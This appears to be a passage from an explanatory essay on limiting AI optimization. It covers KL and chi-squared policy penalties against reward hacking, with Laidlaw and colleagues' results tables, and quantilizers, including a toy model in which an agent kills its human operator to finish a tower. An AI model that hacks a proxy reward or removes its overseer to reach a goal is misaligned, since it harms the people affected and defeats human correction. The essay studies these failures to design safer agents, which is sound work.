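Developers usually train language models by penalizing differences, in each state, between the agent's action probabilities and the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can give a general lower bound on the true gain. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, for example, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the agent gives slightly less of it at each step. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A band applied at every step has the same weakness.

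They trained agents in five environments, with five runs per setting. The table gives the median true reward with the chi-squared penalty for four of these environments, where higher is better. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands. The gridworld is a small game about watering tomatoes.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
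| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on visits to states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy in all four environments. Penalizing visits worked better than penalizing actions in each of them, and the difference was largest for glucose, where small errors accumulate. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty on visits achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement.

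The results are less uniform when the penalty covers visits to states but ignores the actions taken there. In traffic control, this version scored −2.18, well below the −1.29 for the penalty on actions. The researchers report each method's results at the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward, but a designer who cannot measure that reward would have to choose the strength some other way. Visits are also harder to compare than actions, so the method uses a second neural network to estimate the ratios.

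The fifth environment was a language model answering prompts. The two penalties are equivalent there because Laidlaw and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, so limiting the action limits the whole plan. They expect the penalties to diverge when models act over several turns or use tools. For the language model, they compared chi-squared with the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows much more slowly for rare behavior. If the agent produces a response 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, that response counts as about 10 bits in the Kullback–Leibler average and 999 in the chi-squared average. The true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with the Kullback–Leibler penalty, and 16.37 for the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler result varied by 0.27 between runs, so the difference between the two penalties is not convincing.

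### Ten bits of choice

A LessWrong user objected in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits, or about 10 bits when q = 0.001. If the reference distribution favors short descriptions, the best strategy that takes n bits to write down has a probability of at least about 2^(−n), so a quantilizer with q slightly below that probability does at least as well. Conversely, in a fixed list of random samples from the distribution, about one in 2ⁿ belongs to the best fraction 2^(−n), so an optimizer needs only about n bits to point to one. The user thinks that restricting an AI's output is already known to be an unsatisfactory safety measure, and concludes that quantilizers fail as well.

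The two halves compare how well the agents reach their goals, but Taylor's theorem also concerns harm that the goal leaves out. An optimizer with 10 bits of output always makes the same choice. If its strategy has a reference probability of one in a trillion, the optimizer makes it a trillion times more likely, and that strategy could be the only source of an unknown harm. A quantilizer makes it at most 1,000 times more likely. So the optimizer can match the quantilizer's utility without its guarantee.

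Whether 10 bits of selection is safe also depends on the reference distribution. Choosing the best of 1,000 plans that people might have made is fairly safe if fewer than one in a million such plans is disastrous, but choosing the best of 1,000 short computer programs may not be, since one of them could start a powerful optimizer. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a quantilizer that samples from arbitrary programs, but a much weaker reason to distrust one that samples from people's plans.

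### Long tasks

A limit on whole plans applies to success as well as to harm. If people complete a job with probability s, a q-quantilizer completes it with probability at most s/q. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn argues, for example, that a model that imitates a good human is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

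Length makes this worse. Suppose a job needs n steps in a row to go right and people get each one right 90% of the time. Even a quantilizer that ranks plans perfectly has these limits:

| Steps needed | People's chance of success | Quantilizer's chance, q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.7 in a billion | 0.7 in a million |

The quantilizer can manage jobs about 66 steps longer than people could. Each further 22 steps require dividing q by ten, which makes the limit on harm ten times looser. People who can notice and correct their mistakes are much more likely to succeed at long jobs, so the problem is less severe where a failed step can be repeated.

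Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) uses a toy model to show what can happen when a designer insists on success anyway. An agent must place N bricks in a row to build a tower. At each step it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing. With probability 10^(−20), it instead presses a button that kills the human operator and places a normal brick. While alive, the clumsy operator will knock over any tower that contains a wobbly brick.

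Before the killing, only normal bricks lead to success. Afterward wobbly ones do too, which doubles the chance that each remaining step succeeds. Among the plans that complete the tower, the odds of a killing are therefore about

4 · 10^(−20) · 2^N

With 60 bricks, about 4% of the successful plans involve a killing. A killing becomes more likely than not at 65 bricks, and its probability exceeds 99% at 75. If wobbly bricks were harmless from the start, the killing would bring no lasting advantage and would not become likely until N was about 10^20.

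To complete a 75-brick tower every time, a quantilizer would need a q of about 10^(−42), which gives no protection because it allows events to become 10^42 times more likely. With q = 0.001, the chance of a killing stays below one in a quadrillion, but the agent completes the tower at most once in 10^39 attempts.
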